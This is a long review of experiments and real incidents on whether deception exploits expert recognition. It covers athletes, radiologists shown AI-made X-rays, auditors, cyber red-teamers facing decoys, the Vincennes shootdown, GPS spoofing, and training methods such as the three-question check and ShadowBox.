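Athletes are easy to compare with novices because both can try to predict which way a runner will turn. In *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement*, Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006) had skilled and novice rugby players do this while watching films of runners who changed direction, sometimes with a feint. The feints misled the novices but not the skilled players. Yet both groups were more confident in their answers when the runner had feinted, so high confidence was not a sign that the movement was genuine.

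The virtual rugby experiments in *Detecting Deception in Movement* help explain the skilled players' advantage. Experts followed the runner's centre of mass more closely than novices did. When they could move to make a tackle, they also waited longer before committing themselves and made fewer mistakes. Part of their skill therefore lay in not reacting to the first cue. An attacker who could force them to move early might take away some of this advantage, since the honest cue becomes clearer as the runner turns.

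Experts are not always better than non-experts at resisting deception. In basketball, a player can look one way and pass the other. In *Control over the processing of the opponent's gaze direction in basketball experts* (2017), Weigelt, Güldenpenning and colleagues asked basketball players, football players and non-athletes to judge the direction of a pass as fast as they could. All three groups were slower when the passer looked the wrong way, and overall the delay was about the same in each group. But when the previous pass had also been a fake, the delay disappeared only for the basketball players.

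So the basketball players could control their reaction to the passer's gaze once a fake had put them on guard, but the first fake still slowed them. That delay can be enough, because a defender who judges the pass correctly but late may still fail to stop it. Everybody follows other people's gaze, which may be why years of basketball did not remove the effect.

These results fit the review of feints by Güldenpenning and colleagues and are good evidence that experts can learn to resist deception when they face it as often as athletes do.

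### Fractures and tumours that no patient had

Radiologists have much more time than rugby defenders, but few have practised spotting fakes. Between April and August 2025, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays, half genuine and half made with ChatGPT. The radiologists believed at first that their task was to rate image quality and make diagnoses. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 said that some of the images were AI-generated. The study's abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

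The researchers then told them about the fakes and asked them to sort the real images from the fake ones. They got 75% right on average, where guessing would get 50%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by a program built to generate chest X-rays, they got 70% right.

According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), radiologists' scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Their years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, did not predict their scores, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. Many of the giveaways were bones that looked too smooth or fractures that looked too clean. Detailed knowledge of how real bones look may therefore matter more than years on the job.

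JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists were also about 92% accurate in diagnosing what the images showed, whether real or fake. This is the best sign in any of these experiments that a fake can trigger an expert's usual recognition. The fakes contained the features that radiologists have learned to associate with a fracture or a disease, and the radiologists read them as they would read real images. A layperson might not have noticed a fake fracture, and so would not have been misled by it.

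Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the radiologists missed one in five fakes. If that figure refers to the ChatGPT images after the warning, an overall accuracy of 75% means that the radiologists also called about 30% of the genuine X-rays fake. In a hospital, where nearly all X-rays are genuine, this much suspicion would cause far more trouble than it prevented.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer image generators and told four radiologists from the start to look for fakes. The radiologists saw 1,280 fake chest X-rays and 320 real ones, one at a time, along with the disease each was supposed to show. They identified 45% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real images. They did worst on fakes generated from a real X-ray of a healthy person, identifying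 34% of them.

Whenever a radiologist missed one of these more convincing fakes, the researchers later showed it again beside a real X-ray and asked which was fake. The percentages below come from Wang and colleagues' counts for each radiologist.

| Radiologist's experience | Convincing fakes identified alone | Missed fakes identified beside a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 43% | 98% |
| 16 years | 30% | 92% |
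| 13 years | 51% | 71% |
| 4 years | 12% | 69% |

Experience made no clear difference in the second column, except that the least experienced radiologist caught by far the fewest fakes and may have been reluctant to call anything fake. In the third column the two most experienced radiologists did much better, and reluctance can't explain this because one of the two images was always fake. They seem to have known enough to spot the fakes but not to have used that knowledge until they could compare two images. Four people are too few to be confident about this, and doctors rarely have a matching real image available.

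Radiologists can do much worse than this, even when they know they are looking for fakes. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists tried to tell real brain scans from artificial ones that the researchers had made for a medical purpose. They called only 19% of the artificial scans and 17% of the real ones artificial, so they were close to guessing. But AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a study by Cronshaw and Williams in which radiologists did about as well as Tordjman's. How well radiologists do evidently depends a great deal on the fakes and on how readily the radiologists call an image fake.

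An older experiment comes closer to an actual attack, because the researchers altered real patients' scans to change the diagnosis. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 lung scans. They did not know that software had added cancers to 30 of them and removed cancers from another 30. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancers, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancers removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the 20 untouched scans.

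The paper reports success rates of 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones, though the first figure seems to include results from a cancer-detecting program that read the same scans. When the researchers warned the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans, the rates fell to 70% and 90%. The warning helped less with removed cancers, perhaps because the radiologists had nothing suspicious to examine.

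The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, so they had time to think. One of them also tried to distinguish ten real cancers from ten that the researchers had inserted by a cruder method, which left visible flaws. This radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of the real cancers fake. An expert who missed careful fakes could still catch crude ones, as we would expect if detection depends on whether the deception leaves an anomaly.

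### Four fraudulent companies

In *Detecting Deception* (2001), Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues gave 24 partners in international accounting firms four cases about real companies. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed fraud. Many failed to detect it, while a few detected it consistently.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the successes to how those auditors interpreted inconsistencies in the accounts. The auditors considered what the managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. For example, if a company's profits are rising while less cash is coming in, an auditor might conclude that customers are paying late. But he might also reason that the managers want a good year before they sell shares, and that they could have recorded next year's sales early. Both explanations fit the figures, but the second gives him a reason to check when the goods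 left the warehouse. Cohen's experienced naval officers asked similar questions about why an enemy would attack.

Auditors meet so few frauds that those who caught them probably did not learn to detect deception at work. Johnson and colleagues think they learned it from everyday life, where everyone is sometimes deceived. To apply this skill to accounts, they also needed sound knowledge of accounting, and the researchers attribute the other auditors' failures to faults in that knowledge. If they are right, neither general skill at detecting deception nor long experience as an auditor is enough to catch a fraud.

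To test the explanation, the researchers wrote a computer program that followed the reasoning they had described, and it detected the frauds. They then made a version for each auditor by adding the errors that auditor had made, and these versions matched the auditors' results in 84 of 96 instances. This is a good fit, but because the versions were built from the auditors' own errors, it shows that the explanation is consistent more than that it can predict how a new auditor would do. All four companies were also fraudulent, so an auditor who suspected every company would have looked as skilled as one who could tell honest accounts from false ones.

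The experiment shows that people with the same senior rank can differ a great deal in how well they detect deception. It included no junior auditors or laypeople, so it doesn't show whether the partners were easier or harder to fool than novices.

### Decoys for skilled intruders

In computer security, the defender is often the one who deceives. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (Major, Souza and colleagues, 2021) summarises the Tularosa study, in which professional red-teamers spent two days attacking copies of the same network, some of which contained decoys. The researchers also told some participants that there might be deception, which made four groups: decoys only, a warning only, both, and neither.

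Decoys and warnings both hindered the red-teamers' progress towards real targets. Those who faced decoys sent less data to real machines. Those who faced decoys and had also been warned about the deception made less use of a compromised administrator's account than the group with neither decoys nor a warning, although the account was genuine and useful.

Warnings made the deception less effective against the radiologists but more effective against the red-teamers, because the defender gained whenever the red-teamers doubted something real. A radiologist can check a single image for flaws, but an intruder who suspects decoys has reason to doubt every machine on the network. A deceiver may not need to use a fake if he can persuade an expert that fakes are present.

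Red-teamers who believed that deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and become frustrated. It isn't clear which caused which, since someone who is making no progress may start to suspect a trick. The researchers work for American government laboratories that develop this kind of defence, so they have an interest in finding that it works.

### Was it recognition?

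The experiments differ in how much time the experts had and in whether novices faced the same deception.

| Domain | Deception | Time available | Novice comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | False landing, terrain and collision signals | Seconds to minutes | None | 26 of 30 abandoned the first falsified landing; 20 of 30 climbed away from the first false terrain alarm |
| Student pilots | False position, heading and speed | Minutes, in flight | Beginners and advanced students, no experts | Advanced students responded about 10 seconds sooner; all first assumed a fault |
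| Rugby players | Feints by a runner | A second or so | Yes | Skilled players resisted better |
| Basketball players | Looking one way and passing the other | Fastest possible response | Yes | Similar delay overall, but experts adjusted after a fake |
| Radiologists, X-rays | Entirely artificial images | No deadline described | None | 7 of 17 noticed unprompted; 75% accuracy once warned |
| Radiologists, lung scans | Cancers added or removed | About 10 minutes a scan | None | Altered scans nearly always changed the diagnosis; a warning helped somewhat |
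| Auditors | Manipulated accounts | No deadline described | None | Many failed, a few succeeded consistently |
| Red-teamers | Decoys, warnings or both | Two days | None | Slower progress towards real targets |

The rugby experiments come closest to isolating recognition, since they identify the cues each group used and connect those cues to the players' mistakes. But recognition protected the experts in these experiments, while the novices fell for the false cue. The basketball experiment also compares experts with novices, but it can't show that the fake exploits a pattern learned in basketball, because the fake slowed people who had never played.

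The best evidence that deceivers can exploit expert recognition comes from the radiologists. They diagnosed fake images as accurately as real ones, so the fakes must have contained features they had learned to read. But the experiments can't separate quick recognition from careful study, because a radiologist who examines a false scan for ten minutes and reasons correctly about every part of it will still reach the wrong diagnosis, as will a fire commander who deliberates over a false inventory.

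The pilot, auditor and Tularosa experiments show that deception worked on some experts, but not that it worked by exploiting recognition. The pilots may have been following a rule, the auditors may have lacked some piece of accounting knowledge, and a good enough decoy would waste anyone's time. Bhat's experiment provides somewhat better evidence, because the red-teamers trusted planted signs of a weakness where that weakness was very unlikely. They may have reacted to a familiar pattern without considering whether it made sense there, though people without their training also neglect such odds.

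These experiments also don't show how much time pressure helps a deceiver. The deception affected the radiologists and red-teamers even though they were not in a hurry. The pilots were often in a hurry, but none of them faced the same false signal with more time to think. The experts in the rugby simulation waited longer and made fewer mistakes, which suggests that time helps, but they chose how long to wait.

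## Real incidents and what they can show

Real incidents happen without experimental controls, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to recognition rather than trust, habit or bad luck. One of the best-documented incidents is a mistake that involved no deception, which makes it a useful comparison for the cases that did.

### An airliner taken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry used both the ship's data recordings and the crew's testimony (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

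The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It left 27 minutes late and headed straight for the ship. American commanders had warned of a possible Iranian attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. An operator on the Vincennes announced that the plane was sending a military identification code that the crew associated with those F-14s. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer.

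Captain Will Rogers learned of the plane a little under four minutes before he decided to fire. He had planned to shoot when it was 20 miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. In the last half-minute, Rogers heard reports that the plane was descending and speeding up, and he fired.

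| | What the crew reported | What the ship's recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only an ordinary code, which any aircraft can send |
| Height in the last half-minute | Falling | Rising, to about 13,000 feet at launch |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Route | Moving into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles off the centre line |

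The operator may really have received the military code, but from another aircraft. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds he left his equipment set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed it to pick up a reply from a military plane on the ground there.

The captain of another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and judged the same plane to be no threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, what an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of radar signals, and precedent. Rogers also knew about the missing radar signals, but he knew that an F-14 could attack with its radar off. The captain of the Sides had an easier decision, since he wasn't in a gunfight and the plane wasn't heading for him.

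### Why the crew got it wrong

Navy leaders had feared that the ship's new Aegis computer system was to blame, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Fogarty found that it had worked well, so he had to explain why the crew's reports differed from its data. After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, he concluded that stress and "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major role. On this account, the operator who kept the others informed about aircraft was so sure he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously made the evidence fit. He reported, eventually shouting, that the plane was descending, although his screen showed it climbing.

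Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator confused the plane's height with its distance, or read out only the distance and others took it for the height. Two details favour this. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region and reviewed the inquiry, describes the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would report if he took the distance in miles for the height in thousands of feet. The operator also remembered the plane being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. If this explanation is right, the report of a descent began as a slip in reading a screen, though believing that the plane was an F-14 would have made the slip harder to notice.

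Crist put more weight on how Rogers had organised his team. Rogers had given his best air-defence officer a broader job and put an inexperienced officer in the usual position, which removed a check on what the operators reported. The senior officer could have seen the plane's true height on his own console, but he trusted his colleagues. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers mostly relied on him and on large screens that could not show height in real time.

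Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought none of these errors was decisive, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified plane that kept approaching as hostile. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Fogarty's view is more convincing, since Rogers had already held his fire once when a sign of attack was missing.

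The case is only partly a failure of recognition. Fogarty judged most of the air-defence team experienced and qualified, but the ship had never been in combat, so the crew's idea of an attack must have come largely from exercises and briefings. Rogers later gave 16 reasons for considering the plane hostile. If he had them all in mind at the time, he was weighing evidence, some of it false, more than he was matching a pattern.

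Nobody on the airliner was trying to deceive the ship's crew, but the possibility of deception still made the crew's task harder. Crowe argued that the ordinary code and the air corridor proved little, because an attacker might use both as camouflage. That is true, but more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, so the crew should still have treated these cues as some evidence that the plane was civilian. People who fear deception can discount true signals, as the radiologists did when they called genuine X-rays fake.

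### False positions in the air

Armed forces broadcast fake satellite signals, mostly to misdirect drones and missiles, and airline pilots now receive them as they fly past.

Part of an aircraft's terrain warning system checks for dangerous terrain ahead by comparing the plane's satellite position with a stored map of the ground. The pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) explains that a false position can therefore set off a needless alert or suppress a necessary one. The navigation system may also adopt the false position even when the aircraft's other position data are correct.

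*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, a July 2026 bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the effects of spoofing on flight crews. Crews have received false "pull up" alerts while cruising, descending, approaching and landing, and some have responded with steep, uncoordinated climbs. Terrain alerts take priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a pilot responding to a false terrain alert may miss a warning about a real plane nearby. Crews get no cockpit alert that identifies spoofing as the cause.

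It is hard to say how common spoofing is. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, reports that losses of GPS signal rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. But a spoofed receiver may not lose its signal, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. A working group cited by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2024), estimated that about 1,500 flights a day were being spoofed, up from 300 in the first half of 2024. MiGFlug's *GPS Spoofing Up 193%* says that spoofing nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while jamming, which blocks the signal, rose by 67%. Readers should treat both percentages with caution because RTÉ applies them to interference in general. RTÉ also cites reports that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had met suspected spoofing by March 2026.

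Some crews have recognised a false alert at once. In March 2024 Captain Dan Carey of American Airlines heard "pull up" at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, far above any terrain. He told reporters that this was concerning but not startling (To Vima, 2024). In July 2025 the crew of a cargo plane heard the same command at about 8,500 feet over the Mediterranean, after indications that two GPS units had failed. The captain continued to Tel Aviv, according to AeroInside's *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025, double GPS failure* (2025). Both captains knew, independently of the false signal, that there was no high ground near them.

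An incident near Bacău, in Romania, on 2 December 2025 was less clear. BEA, France's air accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in the notice *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*. The crew saw several GPS fault messages as they descended. The navigation system still rated its accuracy as high, although the plane was about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that lines aircraft up with the runway. The crew were trying to get back to the beam when they received a terrain alert. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked controllers to guide them and landed, about 25 minutes later according to the Romanian news site Deșteptarea.

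The fault messages and the radio beam both contradicted the accuracy rating. The notice doesn't specify how long the crew trusted the rating, whether anyone had spoofed the signal, or whether the terrain alert was false. Climbing was sensible even if the alert was false, because a crew that far off course can't be sure what is below.

Crews can't safely learn to ignore these alerts. In January 2026 an airliner approaching Prague dropped below its permitted height at about 3,000 feet a minute. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered CS-TVG operated by TAP* records that the aircraft came within 968 feet of the ground and that the crew reported a terrain warning and climbed. Slides from the FAA, the American regulator, describe the pilot's choice as either ignoring the alert or flying the mandatory escape manoeuvre. The 2024 working group worried that so many false alerts were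 leading to a "normalization of risk".

These reports show that false signals reach airline crews and sometimes change what they do. They are weaker evidence that anyone has exploited the pilots' expertise, because the senders were mostly not targeting pilots, and a pilot who climbs may just be following a rule, as may have happened in the simulator.

### A broken bridge and an escaped wolf

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England, and a picture that appeared to show severe damage to Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure, and 32 services were late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was intact. The transport minister Lord Hendy confirmed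 the incident in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). A law firm's note, CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), cautions that the picture's origin was unverified and the use of AI only suspected.

The picture stopped the trains, but probably not by fooling an expert. Lord Hendy said Network Rail treated it like any other unconfirmed report. One way to tell a sensible precaution from a failure of recognition is to ask whether the operators would have done the same if they had known the report was doubtful. Network Rail did know, and stopped the trains anyway, because a short delay is far better than a train on a broken bridge. The delay also caused little disruption. In BBC comments reposted by a Hacker News user called defrost, the railway expert Tony Miles said that most of the trains at that hour were freight and sleeper services. He thought sending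 a team to check the bridge cost more than the delay.

A false report does more harm when the response takes people away from where they are needed. In April 2026 a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu burrowed out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. A man circulated an AI-made photo that appeared to show the wolf at a road intersection, as AI Directory describes. The authorities changed their search and issued disaster alerts, which delayed the capture, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Wolf Photo Disrupts Emergency Response in Daejeon* (2026). Stopping a train is safe whether or not the bridge is broken, but redirecting a search does harm if the sighting is false, so it mattered more here whether the photo was genuine. However, the OECD's summary is itself AI-generated, and neither account explains who assessed the photo or why they believed it.

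Other fakes reached the police indirectly. NewsNation's *Woman charged after using AI image in false police report* recounts how a woman in North Bethesda, Maryland, sent her husband an AI-made picture of a strange man on their couch. He reported a burglary, and eight police cruisers rushed to the house. Because the husband believed what he was saying, even an expert at detecting lies would not have found one in his report. In Qinghai, China, a man faked a photo of himself in the Yellow River to frighten his wife, and police launched a full-scale search, according to OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026). Police could hardly have waited to authenticate either picture while someone might be in danger. Like Network Rail, they could have responded the same way even if they had doubts.

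### What an incident report leaves out

Nobody has a full count of the deceptions that experts catch. Slides from ICAO (2026) show that pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of the jamming and spoofing detected each month between December 2025 and May 2026. In Aviation Week's article *Spoofing*, a Honeywell director says that EASA reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024 and that the true number is believed to be 50 times higher.

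If crews are more likely to report the cases that go badly, the reports will make them look easier to fool than they are. Suppose crews receive 1,000 false terrain alerts, dismiss 990 and climb after ten. If they report eight of the ten climbs but only 32 of the 990 dismissals, one report in five will describe a needless climb, even though only one alert in 100 led to one. Deceptions that nobody discovers have the opposite effect, making crews look harder to fool because these cases are never reported.

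Some caught deceptions become public because the police arrest someone. In March 2026, a man in Florida showed a sheriff's deputy an AI-made video of people getting into the deputy's patrol car. The deputy went outside and found the car undisturbed, according to True Crime News' *Man arrested for creating deepfake video to prank cop* (2026). *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026) reports that the same month, police in Cicero, New York, rejected a man's damage claim because his photo still had an AI watermark and his car was undamaged. Both checks were easy, and the police in Cicero were under no time pressure, so these cases provide little evidence about experts who have only seconds to decide.

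Hindsight affects both witnesses and readers. Anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will notice its ordinary code and steady climb first, but the crew had to pick these out during a gunfight. Several of the crew remembered the plane at about 7,800 feet, which would fit an attack. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor who gave this figure was remembering the plane's height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. The first public account, which Crowe gave, also described the plane as diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe later reviewed the inquiry that contradicted his account. The preliminary notice about Bacău could also be wrong.

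Even the recordings from the Vincennes can't show what Rogers was thinking. They show which buttons many of the operators pressed and when, to the second, but investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles, so the recordings can't establish whether any of the three called up the plane's height before Rogers fired. The reports on spoofing and fake photos contain even less about people's thinking. They record that a crew climbed or that the police searched, but seldom what anyone thought the signal or the picture meant.

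## Whether training and checks help

Any protection against deception has to preserve most of the speed that experts gain from recognition, because an expert who questions everything may act too late. Researchers have tested several kinds of training that add a short check to recognition. Most of these researchers measured whether people thought differently after the training, and very few tried to deceive anyone.

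### Three questions before acting

Recordings from helmet cameras had shown that British fire commanders often went straight from taking in a scene to acting on it. Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, tried to change this with about an hour of training. One group of commanders learned to ask three questions before acting: Why am I doing this? What do I expect to happen? Are the benefits worth the risks? A comparison group spent the hour on training that followed the existing guidance. Both groups then watched film of a car trapped in floodwater and explained what they would do, but only the group that had learned the three questions had to answer in terms of them.

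The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents. Some wore virtual-reality goggles and dealt with a house fire, a car crash and a fire in a skip. Others handled the same three incidents with real crews on a training ground. A third group answered a call to a disused building that the researchers had set alight.

After the standard training, commanders usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, as they do at real fires. After the goal-oriented training, they more often planned before acting in virtual reality, and did so roughly half the time in the other two settings. The groups differed by at least 1.6 standard deviations in every setting, which is a very large effect. The table shows two other measures, with the standard group's average first. "Predictions" are remarks about how the incident was likely to develop, for example that a fire would spread next door.

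| Setting | Commanders | Predictions per commander | Seconds to respond to a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 and 11.8 | 5.7 and 4.5 |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 2.6 and 1.8 |
| Live fire | 24 | 0.9 and 4.9 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

All the differences in response time could be due to chance, so Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the training did not generally slow the commanders down. The live fire results leave some doubt, because with only 12 commanders in each group they are compatible with either no delay or a delay of about two and a half seconds. A delay that long would seldom matter at a fire, but a pilot who hears a terrain alarm may not have two seconds to spare.

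Cohen-Hatton and Honey also say they don't know whether the changed process led the commanders to make better decisions or communicate better with their crews. The trained commanders had just spent an hour explaining their reasons aloud, so they may simply have voiced more of what they would have thought anyway.

The questions have nevertheless become part of national guidance for the British emergency services. Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* says they support "more effective decisions", but the experiments did not measure how effective the decisions were.

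Nobody lied to the commanders in these experiments. The skip fire came closest to deception, because it didn't go out as expected given what the commanders had heard about the skip's contents. But the researchers pooled the results from the three incidents, so we can't tell whether the trained commanders were quicker to doubt that information. "What do I expect to happen?" is probably the most useful question against a deceiver, because it gives the commander a specific prediction that a fake may not match. The other two questions can't expose a false statement, such as one about what a warehouse holds.

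### The crystal ball

Cohen and colleagues designed a course for naval officers based on their Recognition/Metacognition model, in which a second process checks the results of recognition. Officers learned to build a story around their first reading of a situation, test it against the evidence, judge how many doubtful assumptions it needed, and prepare in case it was wrong. To uncover assumptions, they imagined that an infallible crystal ball had told them their conclusion was false, and had to explain the evidence another way. The instructor then ruled out that explanation and asked for another.

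One exercise came from a real incident in the Strait of Hormuz. Two Iranian fighters circled their airfield in widening loops until they were coming within weapons range of an American cruiser, and repeatedly locked their fire-control radar onto it. Attackers would not normally circle in plain view, so the obvious conclusion was that the fighters were not attacking. The captain decided that the pilots were harassing him, but he got his defences ready. In the exercise, when the instructor said that the fighters were hostile, trainees suggested that the pilots might be distracting the cruiser from another attack or waiting for other aircraft to join them. This is good practice for dealing with deception because trainees have to ask who else might produce the same cues, and why.

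Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice, using a simulation of a warship's displays. They paused the simulation three times to ask questions. In the first trial, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At each pause, the trained officers identified an average of 1.4 pieces of evidence that conflicted with a given conclusion, compared with 0.9 for the others. The second trial had no comparison group. Its 35 officers had four hours of training, and they identified 1.6 pieces of conflicting evidence before the training and 2.6 after it.

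The trials also measured accuracy by comparing officers' judgments about the intent of an approaching aircraft or vessel with those of the retired officer who wrote the scenarios. Each trial used two scenarios, and training made a difference in only one of them. In that scenario, 77% of the trained officers in the first trial agreed with him, compared with 43% of the untrained. In the second trial, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, but the rise was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses, and practice alone might explain it.

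In the first trial, the scenario where training helped involved a search and rescue mission that might have been genuine or a cover for an attack. The retired officer favoured offering help. Trained officers tended to agree with him, while untrained officers were more likely to see an attack. The training therefore seems to have reduced unwarranted suspicion, but the trial can't show whether it would have helped officers recognise a fake rescue. It could have made them worse at this, since they had practised finding innocent explanations for odd evidence.

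In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (1996), Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested the crystal ball technique on Army officers. They gave 29 officers 90 minutes of training and gave eight none. The officers rated how much they agreed with an assessment of an invasion, read new information and rated their agreement again. The trained officers gave no more arguments than the others, but fewer of their statements were irrelevant. The training kept them from abandoning a view too readily on some problems and from holding on to it too long on others. The trained officers did not lose confidence or overreact to new information, but with only eight untrained officers for comparison, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of either kind.

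### Learning from a panel of experts

In 2008 Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York, devised a way to teach expert judgment without experts present. The trainee reads an account of an incident that stops at several points. At each one he ranks options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and writes down his reasons. He then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what they saw that he had missed. Hintze wanted to prepare firefighters for unusual events, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

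*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes Hintze's trial with 29 newly promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the 15 who had not scored 73.6. Hintze did not adjust for any initial difference between the groups.

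Klein and Borders then used the method, now called ShadowBox, to teach Marines how to deal with civilians abroad. Twenty-nine Marines saw the experts' answers and 31 did not. The groups did about equally well on the first scenario. By the fourth, the Marines who saw the answers matched the experts' first choice 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. In a second study, 30 Army lieutenants did the training on tablets in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58%, but that study had no comparison group. Eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers and ten of the 30 lieutenants agreed with the experts less by the end.

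These results depend heavily on who the experts were. Klein and Borders started with eight and dropped five because their answers did not reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. They had a reason, since the five had seen a lot of combat but had little experience of cooperating with civilians. Even so, the study shows only that Marines moved towards the views of three people whom the researchers had kept for holding those views. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how this shift affects performance on the job.

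The trials did not test whether trainees could tell when a civilian was lying. ShadowBox might help them do so if the experts on the panel had faced such lies and could explain how they detected them. But it also teaches trainees to react to the same cues as the experts, and a deceiver who knows those cues could predict what the trainees will do.

*Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 sessions in Scotland based on the same idea, in which doctors in training watched films of experienced colleagues and discussed each step. Many preferred this to acting out an emergency themselves, and they felt free to disagree with the expert on screen. The evaluation relies on their comments and does not measure how they later treated patients.

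### A trial with results on the street

J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) summarises a field trial of a related kind of training. Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah randomly assigned 1,059 Chicago police officers to four four-hour sessions, and 1,011 to a mixture of the department's other courses. In the sessions, officers practised managing their stress, noticing when they were jumping to the worst conclusion, and finding more than one explanation for what they saw.

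Four months later, the trained officers looked at photographs of ambiguous scenes and decided whether someone was committing a crime. They finished faster than the comparison group and remembered more details that supported an interpretation other than their own. In a simulator, they were more likely to shoot at people who posed a direct threat, but they did not shoot more often overall.

On the street, trained officers used non-lethal force about 29 times a month per 1,000 officers, 23% less than the comparison group's 38. They also took about half as many days off for injuries, 0.6 a month per officer rather than 1.2. The evidence that training reduced force is fairly weak, since the result is significant only at the 10% level, but the evidence that it reduced injuries is much stronger. The effects on force and arrests faded over the following year, so officers would probably need refresher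 courses.

This trial is the best evidence that people can learn to consider other explanations without becoming slower or putting themselves in danger. It is weaker evidence about experts, because officers needed only two years' service to take part. The trial also did not involve deception.

### Telling experts to expect fakes

The simplest training against deception is a warning. In Tordjman's study, 41% of the radiologists noticed fake X-rays without prompting, and after learning that fakes were present, the radiologists correctly sorted 75% of the images. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* reports both figures as the share of fake X-rays identified, but they measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the warning helped.

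An experiment with dermatologists suggests that a warning might help experts notice the flaws in a fake image. *When expertise fails* (2026) tested whether dermatologists would recognise that a picture of vitiligo, a disease that causes white patches on the skin, was AI-made. Residents, who are still training as specialists, recognised the fake more often than experienced dermatologists did. After the researchers revealed that it was fake, leading experts could name biologically implausible features, such as the absence of white hair, while the residents struggled to name any. The experts apparently had the knowledge they needed but had used it to diagnose the disease rather than to question the picture. Wang's radiologists, who spotted many fakes only when they saw them beside a real X-ray, may have had the same problem.

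This is a rare case in which less experienced people resisted a fake better than experts did. But there was only one picture, so the residents might not do as well on other pictures.

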